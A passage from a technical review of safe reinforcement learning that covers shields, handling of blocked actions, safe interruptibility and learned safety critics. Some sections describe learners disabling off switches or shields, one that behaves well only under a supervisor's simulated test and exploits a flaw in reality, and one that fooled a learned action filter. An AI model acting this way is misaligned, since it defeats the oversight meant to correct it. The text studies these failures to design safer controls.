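Designers often know what can happen but not how often. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and leave the learner to estimate their probabilities. Their algorithm combines the shield with ordinary tabular Q-learning:

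1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data so far and compute a shield from them.
2. On 95% of steps, take the highest-valued action that the shield allows.
3. On the other 5%, draw an action at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids.
4. After each step, update the Q-table and count the transition.
5. After every 1,000 episodes, return to step 1.

The default shield allows an action if its estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action passes, it allows those whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest.

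The default estimator gives each probability a lower and an upper bound, which move closer together as data arrives. Suppose a shortcut either succeeds or ends in a fall, and the bounds for a fall start at 1% and 99%. If the starting values count as much as ten observations, the bounds after 100 attempts with 4 falls are

lower bound = (10 × 0.01 + 4) / (10 + 100) = 3.7%

upper bound = (10 × 0.99 + 4) / (10 + 100) = 12.6%

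After 1,000 attempts with 40 falls, they are 4.0% and 4.9%. A robust shield, the default, uses the least safe probabilities within the bounds. It blocks the shortcut after 100 attempts and allows it after 1,000. An optimistic shield uses the most favourable probabilities and would allow the shortcut from the start.

The default bounds have no statistical guarantee. An alternative estimator guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that all its bounds contain the true probabilities. But it needs more data, and in some tests its bounds never became narrow enough to be useful.

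### Why random steps ignore the shield

The shortcut example also shows why Brorholt and colleagues let random exploration ignore the shield. A robust shield blocks actions with too little data just as it blocks actions with a known high risk, so it blocks the shortcut until the learner has tried it many times. If exploration had to obey the shield, the learner could never collect that data. When random draws came only from allowed actions, the learner eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from discovering better routes.

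A learner with ε = 0.05 and one fatal action among four still takes that action on one visit in 80, as it would in epsilon-greedy exploration without a shield. The method therefore reduces violations during training but cannot keep them below a chosen limit. This is acceptable when an accident wastes a little money or time, but not when it destroys the robot.

A designer could recover some of the lost safety by using the transition graph, which this method already requires, to identify actions that are certain to cause a violation. This takes no data, and the designer can then remove those actions from the random draws too. The remaining random steps would still carry risks of unknown size.

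### What the tests found

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states. The table shows results for the finished policies under the default settings. The percentages are the average probability of an unsafe episode. The researchers calculated them with a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly from a model.

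| Environment | Task | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random | 8.3% | 14.89 |
| Antlion | Walk around a predator while sometimes slipping towards it | 4.5% | 5.27 |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals on slippery ground without falling into holes | 3.6% | 57.05 |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one | 0.0% | 5.12 |
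| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it | about 4% | 8.27 |

Learners with a penalty but no shield were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes in the crossroads environment and 99.2% in the gravity environment. Their average rewards, not counting the penalty, were higher than those of the shielded learners, at 9.57 and 30.35 respectively. The shield made the policies much safer in these two environments but considerably reduced their reward.

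Much of the adaptive learner's loss of reward in gravity came from not knowing the true probabilities. A learner whose shield used them earned 19.86, more than double the adaptive learner's reward, and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes, almost the same rate as the adaptive learner.

The aircraft result is above the 5% threshold. Usually no action in that task passed the shield's check, so the shield fell back on allowing the safest available action, however dangerous it was. Robust estimates also did not always produce safer policies. In the aircraft task, the learner found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. This narrowed the bounds for that route, making it look safer than less familiar ones, so the shield kept the learner on it.

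Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In antlion, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the rate of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7% and lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74. In gravity, the same change lowered the rate to zero but also lowered the reward to −2.32. Each update changes which actions are available, so Q-values learned under the old shield may be wrong under the new one. An adaptive shield also violates the convergence condition that the shield stay fixed.

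### How far ahead to look

The lookahead had the clearest effect of all the settings:

| Lookahead in steps | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0.0% | 5.12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0.0% | 5.12 |

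In crossroads, the learner chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 or less, the shield allowed the risky road, and the result was the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100, which covered the whole road, the shield blocked the risky road. The lookahead therefore must be at least as long as the delay between a decision and the harm it can cause.

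In gravity, the danger is present throughout, and each increase in lookahead made the policy safer but reduced its reward. Going from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the reward by 95%. Part of the reason is that the threshold stayed at 5%. If the risk were the same at every step, a 5% limit would allow about 0.85% per step over 6 steps but only about 0.026% over 200, which is about 33 times stricter. A designer who lengthens the lookahead should reconsider how much total risk is acceptable over the new period.

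### Computing the shield while the system runs

A conventional shield calculates the risk of every action in every state before training begins, although the learner may never visit most of those states. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead calculate it during operation, and only for the states the learner could reach soon. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake can turn only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing, accounting for every move the other snake might make.

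With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, each of 200 measured calculations took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. An earlier shield for a similar map, with a lookahead of only 10 steps, took about six hours to compute in advance. The tasks were not identical, so the exact ratio means little, but the time saved is large.

A simple Q-learner with this shield had no collisions in training and afterwards won 96 of 100 games with the shield still active, compared with 54 for the same learner without a shield. But the method has no fixed limit on calculation time, so the system must be able to wait if the answer comes late. A service robot can stop at the end of a corridor and wait, but a car at speed may not be able to.

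Könighofer and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the shield after training. A deep Q-network trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while one trained with a shield won only 698. Both won more than 900 when a shield was active during the test. The network trained with a shield had come to rely on it, so the shield has to stay on in deployment.

### Wrong models

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model describes. If the tank's valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 can bring the level to 102. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield also stops blocking actions from the moment the environment does something the model rules out. The game then counts as won for the system, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. The designer should therefore set up an alarm that triggers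 a safe stop when observations contradict the model.

The link between the sensors and the model can fail too. The shield checks actions against the model's current state, which a short piece of code usually infers from the observations. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the shield checks the robot's actions as if the corridor were empty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked as a collision, but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

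Sometimes a designer can't write any model, for example when the robot handles unfamiliar materials. The learner then has to estimate danger from experience, which weakens the guarantee.

### Size and tools

Each additional moving object multiplies the number of states. If a robot and two people can each be in any of 1,000 places, the model has a billion states, and with four people it has 10^15. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The designer can reduce the number of states by leaving out anything that does not affect safety, such as the robot's destination.

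Pranger and Könighofer describe Tempest as the only available tool they know of for building shields in probabilistic environments. It extends the model checker Storm. Their library TempestPy connects it to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, and supports both pre-shields and post-shields. A companion collection of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, automatically generates a model of each world in the language of PRISM, the model checker that Brorholt and colleagues used. For any other environment, the designer has to write the model. Tempest also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

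On a slippery cliff from this collection, shielded learners with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few accidents and earned a high reward early. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward but fell into lava throughout training. The results are averages over five runs with PPO, so they show that the tool works but provide little evidence about Q-learning.

### Signs of failure in the log

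The designer should log how often the shield blocks or replaces an action, how often it uses the fallback, the risk it calculated for each executed action, and whether each observed transition was possible under the model. A shield that blocks nearly every action is probably too restrictive. The threshold may be too low, the lookahead too long or the model too coarse. In a simulator, the designer can check this by raising the threshold and comparing violations and reward before and after.

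Frequent fallback is more serious, because the threshold no longer limits the risk of the actions the system takes. If the system spends hours in states where even the safest action has a calculated risk of 3%, a 1% threshold gives no protection. The learner may have entered a region with no safe way out, perhaps because the lookahead was too short to detect the danger earlier. In an adaptive shield, frequent fallback is normal before the first update, when the learner has almost no data. If it continues, the estimates are still too uncertain or the task is more dangerous than the threshold allows.

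The designer should also compare the calculated risk with the actual violation rate. Suppose the shield's limit is 1% per episode, but 30 of 1,000 episodes contain a violation. If most of these followed random steps that bypassed the shield, the exploration rule is the cause. If the learner took several permitted risks in the same episode, the shield probably needs to keep track of the risk already taken. If the calculated risk was near zero each time, the model is probably wrong, and lowering the threshold will not correct it.

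## What the learner should learn from a blocked action

When a shield replaces the learner's proposed action, the learner sees only the outcome of the action that was executed. Suppose the delivery robot chooses to swerve on the landing and the shield makes it turn back. The reward and the next state then result from turning back. The designer has to decide whether the update changes the Q-value of the executed action, the proposed action or both. This decision affects what the robot proposes later and whether it would be safe without the shield. The same problem arises when a human supervisor takes over the controls.

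### Three possible updates

With a cart parked ahead, the best action the shield permits on the landing is turning back, which is worth 5. Swerving still has its starting value of 10, because the robot has never executed it.

The designer can apply the ordinary update only to the executed action, turning back, and leave the value of swerving at 10. Whenever the robot picks the action with the highest value in its table, it proposes swerving again, and the shield has to block it.

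Another option is to punish the proposed action as well. The update for swerving uses the reward and next state that followed, minus a penalty P:

target for the proposed action = r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − P

The learned value of swerving then settles P points below that of turning back, at 3 if P is 2. In tabular Q-learning, even a small penalty reverses the ranking, because the shield blocks the action every time and the estimate doesn't have to average a rare disaster with a reward. The robot learns to avoid swerving without ever falling, but only in states where it has proposed swerving.

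The designer can also give the proposed action the reward that followed, with no penalty. The value of swerving then settles at 5, the same as turning back, because both actions have the same result when the shield is on. This treats the shield as part of the environment, as the surrogate method of Shani and colleagues treats exploration.

| Update | Value of swerving | What the robot proposes | If the shield is removed |
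|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only the executed action | 10 | Swerving | The robot falls |
| Also punish the proposed action, P = 2 | 3 | Turning back | Safe on this landing, but perhaps not in states it seldom visited |
| Also give the proposed action the reward that followed | 5 | Either | The robot may fall |

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training, whether the learner assigns blocked actions a penalty or the reward that followed. Unsafe proposals can be part of an optimal policy if they carry no penalty, and adding one doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

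Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe similar choices in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that assigning the reward to the executed action suits off-policy methods better than on-policy ones, because the current policy did not choose that action. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use any of the three updates. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, penalizing each intervention improved training.

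### The 15-by-9 grid

Penalties did less well in an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues. A robot using tabular Q-learning with a shield had to visit two coloured regions in order on a 15-by-9 grid without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. In some versions the robot proposed one action at a time, and in others it proposed three, ranked by preference. They ran each version with and without a penalty for blocked actions.

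Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. Part of its advantage probably comes from the ranking, which lets the learner update up to four Q-values in one step, compared with two when it proposes a single action that the shield replaces.

It is less clear why the penalty made things worse. When Q-values are stored in a table, the penalty lowers only the values of blocked actions, so it should not change which permitted route is best. The penalised learners may have explored less of the grid before settling on a route. On the smaller 9-by-9 grid, a robot with a three-action ranking and penalties reached the maximum reward. The experiment is therefore a reason to test a penalty before using it, but not to rule it out.

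Penalties carry another risk with neural networks, because lowering an action's value in one state can lower it in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in the game Craftax, where the action "descend" works only on a staircase. A PPO learner that could choose from all 43 actions started with a probability of about 2.3% for descending. Within 50 million frames, that probability had dropped below 0.01% on staircases, because the learner had learned from thousands of other places that descending was useless. The paper's proof covers policy-gradient methods, but a deep Q-network also shares its weights across states, so a penalty for swerving on the landing might make the robot less likely to swerve around a box in an empty hall.

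### When the maximum includes blocked actions

Updating only the executed action's value causes an error specific to Q-learning, because the update takes a maximum over the next state's actions. A blocked action is never executed, so it keeps its starting value. If the maximum includes blocked actions, the learner values the landing at 10, the starting value of swerving, although the best it can do there is 5. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for entering the landing is then 9 instead of 4.5.

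Suppose another route from the corridor is worth 6. The robot should take that route, but it keeps heading for the landing because 9 is more than 6. Unlike ordinary optimism about an untried action, this error persists, because the shield blocks the action that would correct it. The error also spreads to earlier states, so the state before the corridor gets a target of 8.1 instead of the 5.4 that the other route justifies.

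The error makes places near hazards attractive to the robot, because the shield blocks actions most often there. The shield still prevents a fall, but the robot spends more time where it depends on the shield. If the shield's model is wrong, this extra exposure can cause accidents.

The remedy is to take the maximum only over permitted actions:

target = r + γ · max_{b in A(s′)} Q(s′, b)

where A(s′) is the set of actions the shield permits in s′. On the landing, the target becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the robot takes the other route. Researchers call this masking. Krasowski and colleagues apply the same mask when a deep Q-network chooses its greedy action and when it draws a random one, as does *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Kalweit and colleagues used the same kind of maximum for their cost constraints.

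With a replay buffer, the designer should store the permitted set for s′ with each transition, since the learner may use the transition long after the shield made its decision. The code should exclude blocked actions from the maximum or set their values to a very large negative number. Setting them to zero would be a mistake in a task that gives −1 per move, because every correct value is negative and the maximum would select a blocked action. In double Q-learning, the same exclusion applies when one table is used to select the next action and the other to evaluate it.

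### Why a shielded learner can converge

To show that a shielded learner can converge, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment and the shield into one decision problem. Each state of this problem pairs a state of the environment with a state of the shield, and a pre-shield removes the blocked actions. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof applies. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every available action, which here excludes the blocked ones.

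With a post-shield, the learner can still propose any action, but proposing a blocked one has the same effect as taking its replacement. The replacement probabilities therefore have to stay fixed, and the learner has to observe the shield's state unless the shield's output depends only on the proposed action and the current state of the environment.

This argument applies to a learner that takes its maximum only over allowed actions. It also applies to one that updates the proposed action with the reward that followed, since every proposed action then gets data. It doesn't apply to a learner that updates only executed actions but takes the maximum over all actions, because its values for blocked actions never change and an initial error in them can last forever.

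### Learning while someone interrupts

A learner that converges in the combined problem has learned to act well with the shield in place. This can be undesirable when the shield is a person. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the reward is 0. Carrying boxes therefore averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer considers the outdoor job more important. A learner might also find a way to disable the stop button.

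Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the learner's policy rather than as an event in the environment. During the interruption, the learner follows a policy the designer supplies, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns to choose the actions that would be best with no further interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't prevent it from learning the policy that would be optimal without them. An interruption changes which action the learner executes, and therefore which entry it updates, but not the target for that entry. Q-learning still computes the target from the highest-valued next action. Sarsa uses the next action actually executed, so its target includes the effect of future interruptions.

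The proof for Sarsa uses a problem with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, where nobody interrupts the learner, it can stay and receive 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or receive 1 and move to the second state. It can receive 1 again there, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state.

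A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When the learner computes its target, it draws the next action from its own policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis to any case where the system may execute a different action from the one the policy chooses. They added a rule to the Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. The rule can describe the effect of a shield, a supervisor or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor first tests the policy in a simulator.

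Q-learning tries to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward and E is the average over possible next states. P_A does not appear in the equation, so its solution is the same whether or not something changes the learner's actions. Langlois and Everitt proved that tabular Q-learning converges to this solution if the system executes every action in every state infinitely often. The resulting policy is optimal for a world without interventions, even though the learner trained with them.

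They also proved that Virtual Sarsa, which draws its next action as Safe Sarsa does, converges to the same values as Q-learning under similar conditions. This explains why it drank the whisky despite being on-policy, since the learned values depend on the next action used in the update target. Empirical Sarsa may not converge, because in some problems no policy is consistent with its own values once the intervention rule responds to that policy.

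### A supervisor with a simulator

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The learner first chooses whether to do a job in a simulator or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. In the simulator, completing the job gives a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw gives 1. In reality, they give 2 and 3. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the learner to abort, which gives −3.

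They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps and got the same policy in all 100 runs. The average rewards below follow from the task's rules, with exploration switched off.

| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulator | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
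| Empirical Sarsa | Simulator | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the job | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and always completed the job would average 1.8. The evolution strategy, which searches for whole policies with a high total reward, scored higher by behaving well only in the simulator. This is the most dangerous outcome because the supervisor sees nothing wrong. Q-learning got the worst reward, but its attempts to exploit the flaw were obvious. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices here, since a designer who sees the attempts can correct the reward.

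Empirical Sarsa's values account for interventions at later steps but not at the current one. The agent therefore chose the simulator, because the supervisor would stop it in reality, but it still tried to exploit the flaw whenever it ended up in reality.

Indifference to interventions can be unsafe. It kept Q-learning from disabling its off switch, but it also made it drink the whisky. The evolution strategy and Empirical Sarsa both disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. Recording the intended action makes Q-learning account for a change to its actions only when the change depends on the policy's action probabilities in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor with the simulator.

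### What happens under a strict shield

These results depend on the system sometimes executing the actions the supervisor wants to prevent. In the simulator task, the learner explored with ε = 0.1 and had three actions, so a policy that normally exploited the flaw did something else in about 6.7% of simulated tests. In those cases the supervisor let it act in reality, where it could discover the reward of 3. In the off-switch world, the interruption happened only half the time. A strict shield never lets a blocked action through, so the proof that Q-learning ignores interventions doesn't apply to it.

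Orseau and Armstrong face the same problem and solve it by letting the stop button fail at random. One of their schedules sets the probability that an interruption takes effect to 1 − c′/√n on the n-th visit to a state, where c′ is at most 1. With c′ = 1, if the supervisor presses the button on every visit, it fails about 200 times in the first 10,000. A learner that still prefers the harmful action will take it most of those times. If there are four actions and ε is 1/√n, a learner that has learned to avoid the harmful action will still take it at random about 2.4 times. A smaller c′ lowers these numbers, but the total number of failures still grows without limit.

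This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that gets wet. The proof also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover fatal accidents. For a robot beside a staircase, the designer would have to collect the missing experience in a simulator or do without the guarantee.

Without that experience, Q-learning's behavior depends on the blocked action's starting value. The robot keeps proposing to swerve if that value is 10 and never does if it is −50, regardless of what swerving is really worth. With a neural network, the blocked action's value depends on how the network extrapolates from permitted actions.

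### Masking and the incentive to disable the shield

Masking corrects the learner's values, but it also removes its indifference to the shield. Suppose the best permitted action is worth 5, a blocked action is worth 10 according to the reward, and pressing a switch that turns off the shield takes one step and gives a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a masked learner values pressing the switch at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is more than 5, so it learns to press it. An unmasked Q-learner with correct values assigns 10 to the blocked action and 8 to the switch, so it keeps proposing the blocked action instead of pressing the switch.

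Giving a proposed action the reward that followed creates the same incentive to disable the shield as masking does, because it also makes the shield part of the learner's decision problem. The incentive disappears if the reward already makes the blocked action worse than the permitted ones. The designer can also include the switch in the safety rule, so that the shield blocks any attempt to press it, but this covers only the methods of disabling the shield that the designer has thought of. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the learner found inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

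Masking is the better choice when the shield is computed from a reliable model and the learner cannot affect it. It gives correct values and requires no unsafe actions. Indifference matters more with a human supervisor, whom the learner can avoid, wait out or discourage.

### Several learners at once

Indifference can also fail when several Q-learners share an environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when the car behind is too close, because he fears a collision. The rear car therefore learns to follow closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely even when the road is icy.

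Q-learning in the rear car ignores interruptions of its own actions, but it treats the front car's interruptions as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if each learner observes the actions of all the others and learns a value for each combination of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of learners, and ten cars with five actions each have almost 10 million.

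A less demanding solution is to send every learner a signal when anyone interrupts any of them, and to drop those steps from the training data. Dropping data can bias learning. For example, if every step into or out of a state disappears, the learner cannot discover that the state is reachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that their method avoids this bias under random interruptions that sometimes fail, as in the scheme of Orseau and Armstrong. They left neural networks as an open problem, because a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the learner into.

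### Removing the shield after training

A learner with masked updates has correct values for permitted actions and no information about the others. Its performance can therefore suffer once the shield is gone, by much more than in the Snake experiment of Könighofer and colleagues. Zabounidis and colleagues trained PPO learners on Craftax with masks that removed every invalid action, then tested them without the true masks:

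| Training | Score with true masks | Score without true masks |
|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Masks and a predictor of valid actions | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| No masks | Not applicable | 43.9 |

The masked learner had never had to tell valid actions from invalid ones. Adding a part to the network that predicted the mask from the observation fixed most of the problem, because the predictions could replace the true mask after training. The same approach should work with a deep Q-network, since the shield labels every action correctly at every step.

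However, a predicted mask doesn't guarantee safety the way a shield does. The predictors were about 99% accurate, which is good enough in a game where many invalid actions only waste a turn, but one wrong prediction in a hundred could be far too many beside a staircase.

If the designer still wants to remove the shield, they can first test the policy with the shield on. At each step, the log should record the action the policy would have chosen without a shield or mask. If the shield would have blocked none of these choices in an episode, the episode would have gone the same way without it. If the shield is correct, the share of episodes with at least one blocked choice is therefore an upper limit on the violation rate without the shield. If n independent test episodes contain no blocked choices, the 95% upper limit is again about 3/n. The test doesn't endanger the robot, but its result holds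 only for the conditions tested.

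## Learning what is dangerous when no model is available

Building a correct shield requires a description of what each action can lead to, which may be impossible to write for a silicone limb or a vehicle on unsurveyed ground. The learner must then find out what is dangerous from data. It can estimate risk from its own or recorded violations, or it can keep to the kind of behaviour that has stayed safe so far.

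### Estimating the risk of each action

A safety critic can estimate the probability of a future violation after each action. It learns much as a Q-function does, with violations in place of rewards. If an episode ends at the first violation, a common update is

Q_risk(s, a) ← Q_risk(s, a) + α · ( target − Q_risk(s, a) )

The critic's target is 1 if s′ is a violation and γ · Q_risk(s′, a′) otherwise, where a′ is the policy's next action. With γ = 1, the critic estimates the probability of a violation before the episode ends. A smaller γ makes learning more stable but discounts distant violations more heavily. If an action makes a fall certain on the 17th step, its correct Q_risk value is 0.85 with γ = 0.99 but only 0.19 with γ = 0.9.

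A filter then compares the estimated risk of each proposed action with a threshold. If the risk is at most 0.2, for example, the robot executes the action. Otherwise a recovery policy picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. Two methods established this design. SQRL (2020) trains a safety critic beforehand and uses it to restrict the policy while the policy learns a new task. Recovery RL (2021) adds the separate recovery policy, so that one policy can specialize in the task and the other in escaping danger.

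The filter has no effect until the critic has learned which actions are dangerous. Suppose every entry starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. The entry for swerving on the landing rises to 0.1 after one fall, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three. The robot therefore has to fall three times before the filter blocks that one action in that one state. A neural network may generalize to similar landings, but it may miss some.

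When the critic underestimates an action's risk, the robot takes the action and an accident eventually raises the estimate, but an overestimate persists because the filter blocks the action and no new data arrives to lower it. The recovery policy, like any learner that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

### A filter trained by ordinary Q-learning

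*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains the critic with standard Q-learning and a safety reward. At each safe step, the reward is between 0 and 1 and grows with the distance from the hazard. Entering the unsafe region at step t gives a reward of −1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ)). This design is meant to assign positive values to all states from which the system can stay safe and negative values to all states from which an accident is unavoidable.

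The factor γ^t cancels the discount, which would otherwise shrink the penalty for a late accident. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot is certain to crash at step 20. Before the crash it can collect safety rewards worth at most 8.8. A fixed penalty of 10 would be discounted to 1.2, so the starting state could have a value of up to 7.6 and appear safe. The penalty in the formula is about 82 at step 20, which discounts back to exactly 10, so the value is at most −1.2. The margin narrows as the accident gets further away, which makes small errors in the learned values matter more. The penalty also grows without limit over time, so the method needs episodes of fixed maximum length and a state that includes the time.

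The filter executes the task policy's action if its safety value is above a threshold. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value. Sue and colleagues proved that with exact safety values and a threshold of 0, a system that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. The proof assumes that each action has a predictable result. The guarantee does not hold for learned values, so the designer has to raise the threshold until the filter works in tests.

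The main simulation used Dubins' car, a simple model of a vehicle that steers but can't stop. The shortest way to the goal led through a forbidden circle. The table gives averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes:

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Filter | 7.1 | 100% |
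| Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| Penalty in the reward | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest returns of the methods with no violations, although they varied a lot between runs. It also worked with policies it had not trained alongside. Three of these, including one that chose actions at random, had no violations, and a PPO policy stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes.

Sue and colleagues then tested the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when a current heats metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. They trained the filter in a simulator fitted to recordings of random movements. The simulator's predictions were typically off by about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within the boundary on a fixed sequence of movements that would have crossed it without the filter, but only after they raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative.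 One sequence is weak evidence for a low violation rate, but it shows that a designer can compensate for a poor simulator by giving up some freedom of movement.

The filter protects the system only after training. During training, the task policy and the safety policy learn together from the same unfiltered experience, some of which must end in the unsafe region for the safety policy to learn. This is harmless in a simulator, but training on the limb itself would have meant repeatedly bending it past the limit. Neither policy accounts for the other's objective, so when safety and the task conflict strongly, the system may get stuck, with the task policy steering towards a hazard and the filter steering away from it.

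### A risk budget with a learned critic

*ProSh* is an attempt to apply the filter from the start of training. It requires the expected total cost to stay within a limit and adds the remaining budget to the learner's state. A "backup critic" learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate. At each step:

1. The main policy proposes one or more actions, with probabilities, and allots part of the risk budget to each.
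2. If an allotment is below the backup critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
3. If the average allotment fits the remaining budget, the proposal stands.
4. If it doesn't fit, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.
5. If the budget is too small even for the backup action, the robot takes the backup action.

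Leaving out discounting, the probability in step 4 is

λ = (average allotment − budget) / (average allotment − cost of the backup action)

The delivery robot can take the crowded route, with 0.2 expected bumps, or the empty one, with none, and the limit is 0.1. If the main policy always proposes the crowded route, λ = (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.2 − 0) = 0.5, so the shield sends the robot by the empty route half the time. This is the best policy the limit permits. A shield that evaluates each action separately would have to either forbid the crowded route or always allow it.

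After the step, the robot's budget is the allotment minus the critic's estimate for the action, plus the critic's estimate for the new state. Suppose the robot enters the hall with an allotment of 0.2, and the hall is equally likely to be quiet, with 0.05 expected bumps, or busy, with 0.35. The budget becomes 0.05 if the hall is quiet and 0.35 if it is busy, so bad luck doesn't leave the robot without a permitted action. The average budget is still 0.2.

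All of this depends on the critic. If it estimates 0.1 bumps for the crowded route instead of 0.2, the shield never intervenes and the robot exceeds its limit on average. *ProSh* proves that the expected discounted cost is at most

starting budget + 2 · Δ / (1 − γ_c)

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, including those the learner has never tried. The experiments used γ_c = 0.995, so an error of 0.01 can add 4 to the cost. For comparison, a limit of 10 spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps is only about 2 after discounting.

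Exploration loosens the bound further. If one step in a hundred used an arbitrary action with a cost of up to 1, the bound would grow by about 134, while the highest possible total cost is 200. In theory, the designer can subtract this amount from the starting budget, but here nothing would be left. Actual costs should be far lower than the bound, which assumes the worst possible noise.

The paper lists conditions under which the critic's error shrinks to zero. In the tabular case, these are exact Q-learning and sufficient exploration, so the agent must again try dangerous actions. In a second theorem, which covers only environments without randomness, the paper proves that the shield does not exclude the best permitted policy as the error vanishes.

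The tests compared a TD3-based version of ProSh with five other methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each, typically of a million steps. TD3 is an off-policy relative of SAC. On the two speed-limit tasks, ProSh's average cost stayed under the limit of 10 throughout training. On the two circle tasks, it did so only "after a few steps". On the two goal tasks, where the limit was 5, its average cost was smooth and mostly under the limit, but some runs exceeded it. CPO and FOCOPS, two on-policy methods, got more reward on the goal tasks but exceeded the limit even late in training. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining budget, was safer than ProSh on these tasks but got almost no reward.

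These are good results for a method that learns its own shield. But the initial excess on the circle tasks occurred when the critic had been trained least. The paper suggests a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the critic improves. That would help if the learner could measure its critic's error, which is difficult for actions it has never taken.

Training the critic beforehand still requires accidents to learn from. These can come from a simulator or an archive of past crashes. If neither exists, someone has to cause accidents with the real machine. This may be acceptable for a cheap robot in a padded room, but not for a machine that can injure someone, for which the second approach is more attractive.

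### Learning only from behaviour that stays safe

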